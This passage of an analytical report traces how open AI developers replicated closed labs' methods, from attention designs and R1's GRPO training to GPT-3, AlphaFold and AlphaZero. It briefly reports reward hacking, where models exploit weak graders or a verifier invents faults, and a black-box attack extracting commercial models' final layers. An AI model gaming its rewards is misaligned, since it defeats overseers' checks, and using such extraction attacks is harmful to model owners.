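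DeepSeek-V4 also merges several neighbouring tokens into one entry, whereas latent attention keeps roughly one entry per token, according to *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026). Some of V4's layers merge small groups of tokens and use an indexer to choose among the merged entries. Others merge much larger groups and attend to all the merged entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens unmerged, since those usually matter most.

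Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention gets rid of the growing cache altogether in most layers. Each of these layers has a table of numbers *S* whose size never changes. For a new token with key *k* and value *v*, the layer first fades the old contents by multiplying each row of *S* by its own number between 0 and 1. It then looks up the value that the faded table currently gives for *k*, which is *S*ᵀ*k*, and corrects the table by a share *β* of the error:

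*S* ← *S* + *βk*(*v* − *S*ᵀ*k*)ᵀ

The layer therefore writes only new information. However, a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long document, so Kimi K3 uses delta attention in only 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use latent attention, which can still look up individual tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that these 24 layers need about 25 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens, about a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B would need.

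| Design | First release | Saving its developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Cache 93% smaller than in DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Main attention uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens |
| Delta attention | Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Cache up to 75% smaller than with full attention |
| Merged tokens with sparse attention | DeepSeek-V4, first half of 2026 | At a million tokens, 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2 |

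The figures in the table have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Some also reflect changes other than architecture. V4, for example, stores most of its cache at lower numerical precision, which nearly halves the cache's size without changing how attention works.

Other developers took these designs directly from the papers and code. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that combines DeepSeek's indexer with an attention-output gate that Alibaba's researchers had published. Kimi K3 uses the same gate and DeepSeek's latent attention alongside Moonshot's own method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose developers chose delta attention after comparing it with the related method in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Delta attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

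Even so, A.X K2 came out eleven months after DeepSeek published its indexer, and the AliceAI report came out thirteen months after Kimi Linear. Zhipu was faster and had DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 within about five months. Some delay like this would remain even if closed labs published everything.

Closed labs may have adopted these designs too, in which case inventing more efficient attention did not help open teams narrow the gap. Outsiders can't check this, because closed labs don't say which attention designs they use. DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning was still about three to six months behind the best closed models, so its efficient attention was not enough to catch up. The remaining gap could come from training, computing power or a better closed design.

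Published designs also go out of date. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had described a second version of V4's sparse attention in a network with a new overall layout. A closed lab that copied V4's attention from the paper in June would have been a version behind within three months.

### Working out a hidden architecture from outside

Users of a closed model can learn a little about its design from its answers. Carlini and colleagues did this using a language model's last step, which turns a list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, where *h* is the model's width. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but all the scores come from only *h* numbers, so at most *h* lists of scores can be independent of each other. An outsider can therefore find the width by counting how many score lists they can collect before new ones stop adding information.

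For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the whole last layer of two small commercial OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the output. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had not published. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive. But the last layer is a small part of a model, and it doesn't reveal how attention works or whether the model has experts.

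Newer methods need less access but are less accurate. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated models' width, number of layers and total size from response times and the limited probability information that some services still return. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and size were off by about 53%. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, and a typical attempt used about 400 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000 per model.

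Two other researchers estimated model size from what models have memorized. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how well models continue famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and concluded that GPT-5.4 has at least 111 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used obscure factual questions and estimated that the same model has between 334 billion and 3.4 trillion. The two results are compatible but leave a tenfold range of possible sizes.

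Training can also distort such estimates. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing more questions, not to its being smaller. Neither method shows how a model arranges its parameters. Nikolić could not tell whether any of the 21 closed models in the study was a mixture of experts, a question people were already asking about GPT-4 in 2023.

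Some people have tried to guess a closed model's whole design. Anthropic published no technical paper on the architecture of Claude Mythos, so the programmer Kye Gomez started a public reconstruction called OpenMythos (TechBriefly, *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer*, April 2026). Gomez guesses that Mythos runs the same block of layers several times, which would let it do more computation on hard problems without more weights.

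The blog post *Architecture verified mythology intact* reports a test of a version of OpenMythos with about a billion parameters. The code behaved as published research on looped models predicts. In a small training experiment, two variants without the design's stability constraint stopped learning within 20 steps, while the variant with the constraint kept learning. The post concludes that the design is coherent but that "nothing I did tells you anything about Claude Mythos".

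To match Mythos, someone would have to train a model like this at enormous scale. If that model reached the same capability, it would count as a replication even if Anthropic had used a completely different design. If it fell short, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the guess about the design was wrong or the training was worse. This makes it hard to identify an architecture that open teams have tried and failed to match, because they usually can't see the closed model's design.

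Closed labs sometimes reveal some of their design choices by releasing open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were mixtures of experts with fairly conventional attention. DeepSeek-V4 uses an adjustment also found in those models, which lets part of an attention layer ignore the earlier text when none of it is relevant. But OpenAI may have kept a better design for its paid models.

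These cases include only designs that became public or that outsiders at least suspected. A closed lab could be using an architecture that nobody outside has thought of, and users would notice only that the model was capable or cheap. The cases therefore can't show what share of architectural secrets last.

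## Case histories of post-training methods

Post-training offers clearer cases than architecture because closed labs have announced new abilities on known dates while keeping the methods secret. Anyone can therefore measure how long open teams took to catch up.

### From o1 to R1

The best-known case began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI introduced a model called o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* and released an early version, o1-preview. o1 writes a long reasoning trace before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's previous main model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

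OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more computation on each problem. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. It published a few complete reasoning traces, but users otherwise saw only summaries. Its reasons for hiding the full traces included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

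On January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released R1 along with its weights and a paper on its training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam. DeepSeek compared R1 with o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 won six of them, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Epoch AI expected o1 to be a little better overall, since labs tend to publish results that flatter their own models.

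The lag behind o1-preview was even shorter, at 77 days. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview on November 28, 2024, and reported an AIME score of 50%, compared with about 45% for o1-preview.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's training algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. The algorithm then gives answer *i* an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

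*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

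A right answer counts for more when it is rare. If one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are right, each gets +0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Two further terms stop the model from changing too quickly. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding increases once this ratio passes 1 + *ε*, where the developer chooses *ε*. It also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from an earlier version of itself.

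An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), works in much the same way but needs a second network, the value model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. This network is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from this procedure alone. DeepSeek started with the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it no examples of good reasoning. Each training step used 32 problems, with 16 answers per problem. Over 10,400 steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of the paper had reported a rise to 71.0%. The revised version describes a jump in accuracy after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

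R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training without any instruction to write more. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. OpenAI had hidden the traces that would show such habits in o1. DeepSeek reports producing these habits by rewarding correct answers, although OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI models' outputs.

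R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. It first fine-tuned the pre-trained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. That version scored 59.0% on the AIME. Two rounds of reinforcement learning, with more fine-tuning in between, raised the score to 79.8%.

### What was public before R1

DeepSeek already had GRPO when OpenAI announced o1. Shao, Wang and colleagues had published it seven months earlier, in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). They used it on a model with 7 billion parameters and scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to estimate how good an answer is.

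Ai2, the American non-profit lab behind OLMo, published the other main ingredient in November 2024, two months after OpenAI's announcement and two months before R1. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train models on about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. They found that the check alone worked better than the check combined with a reward model's score. They also released their data and code. At the time, no developer had published the post-training data for any model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes.

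| | DeepSeekMath | Tülu 3 70B | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Parameters (billions) | 7 | 70 | 671, of which 37 per token |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Source of the reward | Trained reward model | Automatic check | Automatic check |
| Longest answer in training (tokens) | 1,024 | 2,048 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Effect of reinforcement learning | MATH test: 46.8% to 51.7% | MATH test: 62.3% to 63.0% | AIME: 15.6% to 77.9% |

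The gains aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and the first two models had already been through other post-training. But R1-Zero clearly started from a much stronger model than DeepSeekMath did, and it was allowed far longer answers than either of the others. OpenAI's announcement had given rivals a reason to allow such long answers by reporting that accuracy kept rising with more thinking time as well as with more reinforcement learning.

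Earlier public results had given less reason to expect this. Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model reach the right answer more consistently, but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. They concluded that the training seemed to bring out answers the model could already produce, without improving its underlying ability. A team that knew only this result might have hesitated to spend heavily on the method, but doing so was much less risky after o1.

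DeepSeek therefore seems to have mostly rediscovered the method behind R1 after a strong hint from OpenAI. DeepSeek had its own algorithm and a good base model, and OpenAI supplied the evidence that a large training run was worth the money. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the two companies' methods are.

The recipe would have been much less useful without a good base model. Epoch AI thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a good, cheap and fast model such as V3, because a weak model rarely finds a correct answer to learn from. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, Lambert suspected that the training would fail on older base models whose pre-training text contained no examples of instructions and answers. V3 came out in December 2024, so some of the 130 days may have been spent waiting for a suitable base model rather than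 searching for a method.

#### How much compute R1 and o1 needed

Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero had taken about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $1 million. Pre-training V3 had taken about five times as many operations, 3 × 10²⁴. In a later essay, Epoch AI put R1's total at 4 × 10²⁴ and guessed 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If both figures were right, DeepSeek would have matched o1 with a tenth of the compute, but the figure for o1 is speculative. It depends on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training.

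Epoch AI's estimate for R1 also proved unreliable. DeepSeek's first paper did not give the number of problems per step or answers per problem, so Epoch AI used DeepSeekMath's figures of 1,024 problems and 64 answers. Over 8,000 steps, that is about 524 million answers. The revised paper gives 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or only 5.3 million. A technical summary, *DeepSeek R1*, lists 147,000 GPU-hours for all of R1's post-training, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. Neither estimate includes failed experiments or the roughly $5 million cost of pre-training V3.

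Outsiders know even less about other reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calls DeepSeek the main exception to the secrecy about reasoning training. It uses R1 as a baseline for guessing o1's compute because the two models scored similarly.

OpenAI stayed ahead while DeepSeek was catching up with o1, and much of that lead came from compute. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that, according to OpenAI, o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1.

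OpenAI's closed competitors may have needed far less time than DeepSeek to reproduce o1's basic method. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The actual lag was arguably longer, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. But if the story is true, a well-equipped lab could work out the basic method within weeks, and most of the remaining delay came from training and releasing a product.

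### The details that R1's paper left out

DeepSeek's paper disclosed much more than OpenAI's announcement, yet other teams struggled to repeat its results. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes one attempt. DeepSeek had also applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported an AIME score of 47. When the DAPO team trained the same model with plain GRPO, it scored only 30.

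The team then added five changes one at a time.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| + Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| + Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + Replace problems whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own result with the same base model | 47 |

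The first and third changes deal with answers that run too long. Plain GRPO cuts them off and treats them as failures, so it can penalize sound reasoning for being long. In the final version, answers of up to 16,384 tokens carry no length penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly, reaching a full point at 20,480 tokens.

The DAPO team's second change was to raise the upper limit set by *ε* from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. The model therefore keeps using phrases that were already likely and stops trying others, and its answers to a problem become nearly identical. At 0.28, the 1% token can reach 1.28%.

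Equal weighting corrects a bias against long answers. Plain GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. The last change fills every batch with problems that the model can learn from. If all the answers to a problem get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. This change raised the score by 8 points, more than any other, but the size of each gain depends on the order in which the team added the changes.

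With all five, the DAPO team beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. It published the result on March 17, 2025, 56 days after R1, and released its code and 17,000 training problems. The missing details were like the short wire in the TEA laser, because readers of the R1 paper knew the principle but still got much worse results without them. These details were found faster than the wire because software experiments leave precise records and many teams were running similar ones at the same time.

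DeepSeek's revised paper shows that DeepSeek, like the DAPO team, had found the usual limit too tight, though the two chose very different values. The paper gives *ε* as 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which would let a token at 1% rise to 11%, and calls this setting crucial. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added technical details after Nature's reviewers commented on the paper. By then, open teams had their own working recipe. In October 2025, for example, *Reasoning Curriculum* used DAPO's version of the algorithm as a standard component.

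Published improvements do not always work so well at other labs. After visiting Chinese labs in 2026, Lambert told the podcaster Grace Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that the labs test DeepSeek's ideas and find that some don't help their own models. Labs differ in their chips, data and deployment plans, so a recipe tuned for one lab may be less useful to another. These differences slow copying even when methods aren't secret.

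### Olympiad proofs

AIME answers are whole numbers, which a program can check instantly. A proof is harder to score because its conclusion can be true even when its argument is faulty. Guo and colleagues had named tasks without a reliable check as an open problem for their method, because a model in training learns to exploit the weaknesses of the network that grades it.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had earned 35 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Neither company explained in any detail how it scored proofs during training. Neither offered its medal-winning version to the public that summer, so rivals had few of the models' outputs to use for distillation.

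DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 on November 27, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. It reported a gold-medal score on the same problems and published its method. DeepSeek trained one model, the verifier, to grade proofs and list their faults, then used the verifier's grades as rewards for a second model that wrote proofs. The verifier could earn high rewards by inventing faults in bad proofs, so DeepSeek added another check on whether the faults were real. DeepSeek also trained the second model to grade its own proofs and correct them before submitting them.

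The two results are not exactly comparable, because DeepSeek's model attempted the problems months after the contest, when solutions were public, and it specialized in mathematics, while OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Even so, this case is in one respect stronger evidence than R1 that secrets don't last. Much of R1's recipe was already public when DeepSeek released it, but here DeepSeek had to solve a problem that it had recently called open.

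### Coding agents and their training environments

Agents that write software and use tools are the hardest current case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results in a loop. An agent's training environments must copy whatever it will act on, which may include code, websites and office programs.

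R1 could not use search engines or calculators, and it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Guo and colleagues explained that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because those tasks take so long to evaluate. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had waited an hour for a task to finish, the run would have lasted about 433 days.

One solution is to let some chips generate new attempts while others train on earlier ones. Lambert and colleagues already did this for Tülu 3. But the model may have changed by the time it learns from an attempt, which can make training unstable or hard to reproduce. Zhipu's February 2026 report on GLM-5 describes such a system for agents that work on long tasks. The idea is public, but each lab still has to build and debug the system.

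#### What environments cost and who makes them

A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer, but an environment also needs software that runs reliably thousands of times and tests that the model can't pass by cheating. If the 17,000 problems in DAPO's collection were environments that cost $500 each (an illustrative price), the set would cost $8.5 million. The developer would need more environments as the model improved, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves.

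Closed labs build environments themselves and buy them from specialist companies. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Chinese labs seem to have started buying later. In his July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert recalled that they had seemed to use little outside data when he visited that April. By July he was hearing of new Chinese data companies and of labs that wanted to buy. His guest, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, warned against believing everything the labs had told them.

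Open-weight developers describe their environments but publish few of them. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had trained V3.2 with more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, many of which it had generated automatically. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes more than 20,000 artificial tools for producing practice tasks. Rivals can learn from such reports roughly how much to build and how to automate the work, but they still have to make the environments themselves.

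Ai2 went further with Olmo 3, released in November 2025, by publishing its reinforcement learning data and code. That training covers mathematics, programming problems, instruction following and chat, but not long tasks that use many tools. The most complete public recipe therefore covers the skills that were new in 2024 better than those that closed labs are competing over now.

#### Can open teams replicate environments and user data?

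Brand thinks buying training environments will help open models catch up. A company that has built an environment for one lab has a strong incentive to sell it again, and a later buyer may get a discount. Exclusive contracts could prevent this, but a competing supplier could still build something similar. Guo and colleagues wrote that an environment for simple tools was "not hard to build". Automatic generation also supports Brand's view, since a better model can write more of the next model's practice tasks.

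The opposing argument is that followers can't catch up just by buying or copying a few thousand environments. Epoch AI argues that distillation alone can't teach a model to reason across many settings, so followers still need their own environments and large training runs. A richer lab can afford more of both, so it could stay ahead even without secrets.

The range of situations a lab trains on may matter more than the total number. Brand found Kimi K3 roughly as good as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for his own programming and liked its simpler code, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, caught unusual cases that K3 had missed. Lambert also thinks the leading closed models are most valuable for less common tasks. One user's experience, like Brand's, is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if closed labs trained on a wider range of situations.

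Those situations could come from user data. When an agent fails at a real job, its developer can turn the failure into a new environment if the developer's terms allow this and it can see what happened. ChatGPT has about a billion users and Anthropic serves many businesses, while the Chinese labs have far fewer paying customers. Publishing weights leaves a lab with even less user data, because people who run a model on their own machines send no logs to its developer.

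It isn't clear how much this matters. R1 needed little user data. DeepSeek used some questions from consenting users, alongside questions from public datasets, to train the reward model for helpfulness, but its own model wrote and judged the answers. Brand and Lambert also see an advantage in having few customers, since a lab can then put more compute and attention into its next model. Brand took DeepSeek's daily updates to a preview model as a sign that the lab had a fast source of feedback, although Lambert guessed that the updates were just successive versions from one training run.

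Companies with their own customers can fill part of the gap. Lambert expects that they could train Kimi K3 further on specialised tasks and probably match the best closed models on those tasks. A software company, for instance, knows which of its users' problems an agent fails to solve, and can build training environments from them without Moonshot's help. But it has little reason to publish the improved model or the data, so its progress may never reach open-weight models.

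## Earlier replications, from GPT-3 to AlphaFold

GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaZero are old by 2026 standards, but they are still useful cases because enough time has passed to see how each one spread, and because their developers disclosed different amounts of information.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and could attempt a new task given a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI described the architecture and the main training settings, but it kept the weights private and sold access to the model.

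In 2022, Ben Cottier studied what happened next for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He compared nine language models, estimated the compute, money and staff behind each, and consulted about 30 experts. He counted a model as a replication if a team had trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. He warned that many of his estimates could be wrong by a large factor.

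By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher. It kept the weights private and did not describe the model publicly for another year. During 2021, AI21 Labs in Israel and a partnership between Microsoft and NVIDIA announced models at least as large as GPT-3, and they also kept their weights private. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, but researchers had to apply for access. Two months later, an international project called BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download.

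For most teams, the main obstacle was compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained large models. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that experiments and failed runs brought the total to $49 million. Meta's total for OPT-175B was lower, at about $6 million, mostly because it had newer chips. DeepMind and Google already had enough compute and skill in 2020, but in his view they didn't know that such a large model would be so useful until OpenAI's GPT-3 paper showed it. He guessed that without that paper and OpenAI's earlier work on scaling, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover this, though he thought anything from one to 18 months was plausible.

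The 16-month gap between Gopher and OPT-175B therefore had little to do with secrets. Several companies could match GPT-3 in that time, but none wanted to release its model openly.

#### How good was OPT-175B?

Meta's OPT-175B was a poor copy of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, called the two models comparable and found that they roughly matched on 10 of 16 tasks when the prompt contained no examples. OPT-175B did somewhat worse with examples, and learning from them was GPT-3's main advance. Its average score was about 2% lower, so it just met Cottier's threshold for a successful replication. He later wrote that it was very likely significantly worse overall and that he would probably no longer count it as a success.

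Closed models also did better in independent tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compared 30 models under the same conditions and found a consistent gap between the open ones, including OPT-175B and BLOOM, and the best closed ones. But the leading models had extra training in following instructions, so the gap overstates how far the open models were behind the original GPT-3. Scores also depended heavily on the format of the questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when given each ending separately and 30.2% when given them all together.

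Meta had enough compute to match GPT-3's training run. OPT-175B and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a standard estimate, each took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations to train. Meta also had OpenAI's published settings, two more years of public research and 992 recent NVIDIA chips.

The researcher Jingfeng Yang suggested several explanations in a blog post, *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023). OpenAI had used a classifier to remove low-quality web pages, while Meta and BigScience had not. Meta also had much less text, 180 billion tokens to OpenAI's 500 billion, so its model trained on much of it twice.

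Training was also unstable. Meta stored the weights in a number format that can't represent anything above 65,504, and Yang thought this may have contributed to the instability. Zhang and colleagues restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. They also changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, several times.

Yang partly blamed secrecy, since OpenAI never released its data or fully explained how it had prepared them. However, the GPT-3 paper described the page classifier in an appendix. Meta could have built something similar but apparently didn't realise how much the classifier mattered. The laser builders had the same problem with written instructions.

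#### The first clear match

GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, came closer in August 2022. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that the model approached GPT-3's score of 43.9 on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and beat GPT-3 on a set of reasoning tasks with no examples in either model's prompt.

Meta's next attempt, LLaMA, was more convincing. It came out in February 2023, 33 months after GPT-3. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although it was trained only on public data. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and someone leaked them publicly about a week later.

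Training the 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 7.8 × 10²² operations, a quarter of what OPT-175B had used. One reason for the improvement was a DeepMind paper from March 2022, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Touvron and colleagues used an even smaller model and more text than the paper recommended, because small models are also cheaper to run. They also filtered web pages with a classifier that favoured pages like those Wikipedia cites.

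Cottier found that compute limited who could try to replicate GPT-3. Among those who could afford the compute, know-how determined who succeeded, and much of that know-how came from a closed lab that chose to publish. Open teams might have needed longer than 33 months if DeepMind had not published its finding.

### AlphaFold

On November 30, 2020, the organisers of CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes that proteins fold into, announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. DeepMind gave a talk about the method but did not publish a paper or code at the time.

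A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington started from that talk. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas that DeepMind had disclosed. One was to pass information back and forth between the part of the network that handles the amino-acid sequence and the part that handles the distances between amino acids. The group tried many combinations of the five ideas and soon beat its own earlier method. It then improved the predictions further by adding a third part that handles positions in space, and called the result RoseTTAFold.

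RoseTTAFold was running in a public test by May 15, 2021, five and a half months after the contest. Baek and colleagues said it was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2, possibly because their chips had too little memory for larger models. But it could predict the backbone of a typical protein in about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card, while DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on individual predictions.

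Epoch AI describes the group as a small team of academics, but the group had come second to DeepMind at CASP14 and was perhaps the best qualified in the world to understand the talk.

Nobody knows how long Baker's group would have taken to close the remaining gap, because DeepMind published its full method on July 15, 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. DeepMind also released the code, Fortune (2021) reported, but it withheld the training code and prepared training data, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*.

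An academic project called OpenFold filled that gap. *OpenFold* described a full retraining in November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind's paper. *OpenProteinSet* reports that on 90 targets from the next contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The retraining took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000 at $2 an hour, and the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time. But the retraining wasn't fully independent, because to save money the team used DeepMind's weights to predict the structures of about 270,000 proteins and added those predictions to the training data.

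#### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules. The paper appeared in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, with a detailed description of the method but no code. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions and barred commercial use. More than a thousand people signed a protest letter, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on November 11, though academics had to apply for the weights.

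Others had caught up by then. The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on September 9, four months after the paper. The company reported that the model placed 77% of drug-like molecules correctly on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in mid-November, along with its training code, under a licence that allowed commercial use. They estimated that AlphaFold 3 had taken about four times as much computing time to train as Boltz-1.

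These scores make the models look more equal than they were. AlphaFold 3 still tended to do better in later comparisons, particularly at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets, which matters a lot in drug development. The OpenFold team released its own version in October 2025, but called it a preview because it did not yet match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule.

AlphaFold 3 spread faster than AlphaFold 2 even though DeepMind tried harder to control it. By 2024, several groups had working AlphaFold 2 code to build on, and drug companies had given investors a good reason to fund a copy.

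### Chess, Go and StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. A network looks at a position and gives a probability *p* for each move and a prediction *v* of the final result. A search then explores the promising moves and produces better probabilities *π*. After each game, with result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

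so that the network predicts results more accurately and learns to choose the moves that the search preferred. DeepMind published this method in December 2017, along with most of the details that a rival would need. It didn't release the program.

Volunteers started Leela Chess Zero a month later and donated time on their own computers to generate practice games, a task for which DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In May 2019, 17 months after the AlphaZero paper, Leela beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of a major computer tournament. Stockfish had improved considerably since AlphaZero beat it, so Leela was probably stronger than AlphaZero by then, but the two never played each other.

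A well-funded team could do this much faster. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the version for the board game Go, in October 2017. Facebook, as Meta was then called, trained its own version on about 2,000 GPUs and released it with weights in May 2018. The program won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. The following year, an open project called KataGo used better training methods to surpass Facebook's program after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. An open project could therefore make up for a large shortage of compute, but only after others had spent heavily to show that the approach worked.

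Replication went differently for StarCraft II, a real-time war game. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races. DeepMind's paper described the method in detail. The company had trained twelve agents for 44 days on 32 chips each, or about 400,000 chip-hours. The best-known open version, DI-star, built by a Chinese group, played at a high level, but the agent the group released could play only one race, against opponents using the same race.

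The apparent failure to replicate this may only reflect that open teams made much less effort. A StarCraft program had little commercial value, and researchers soon moved on to language models. OPT-175B is a better example of failure despite equal effort, because Meta used as much compute as OpenAI had and still got a worse model.

### Images, video and speech

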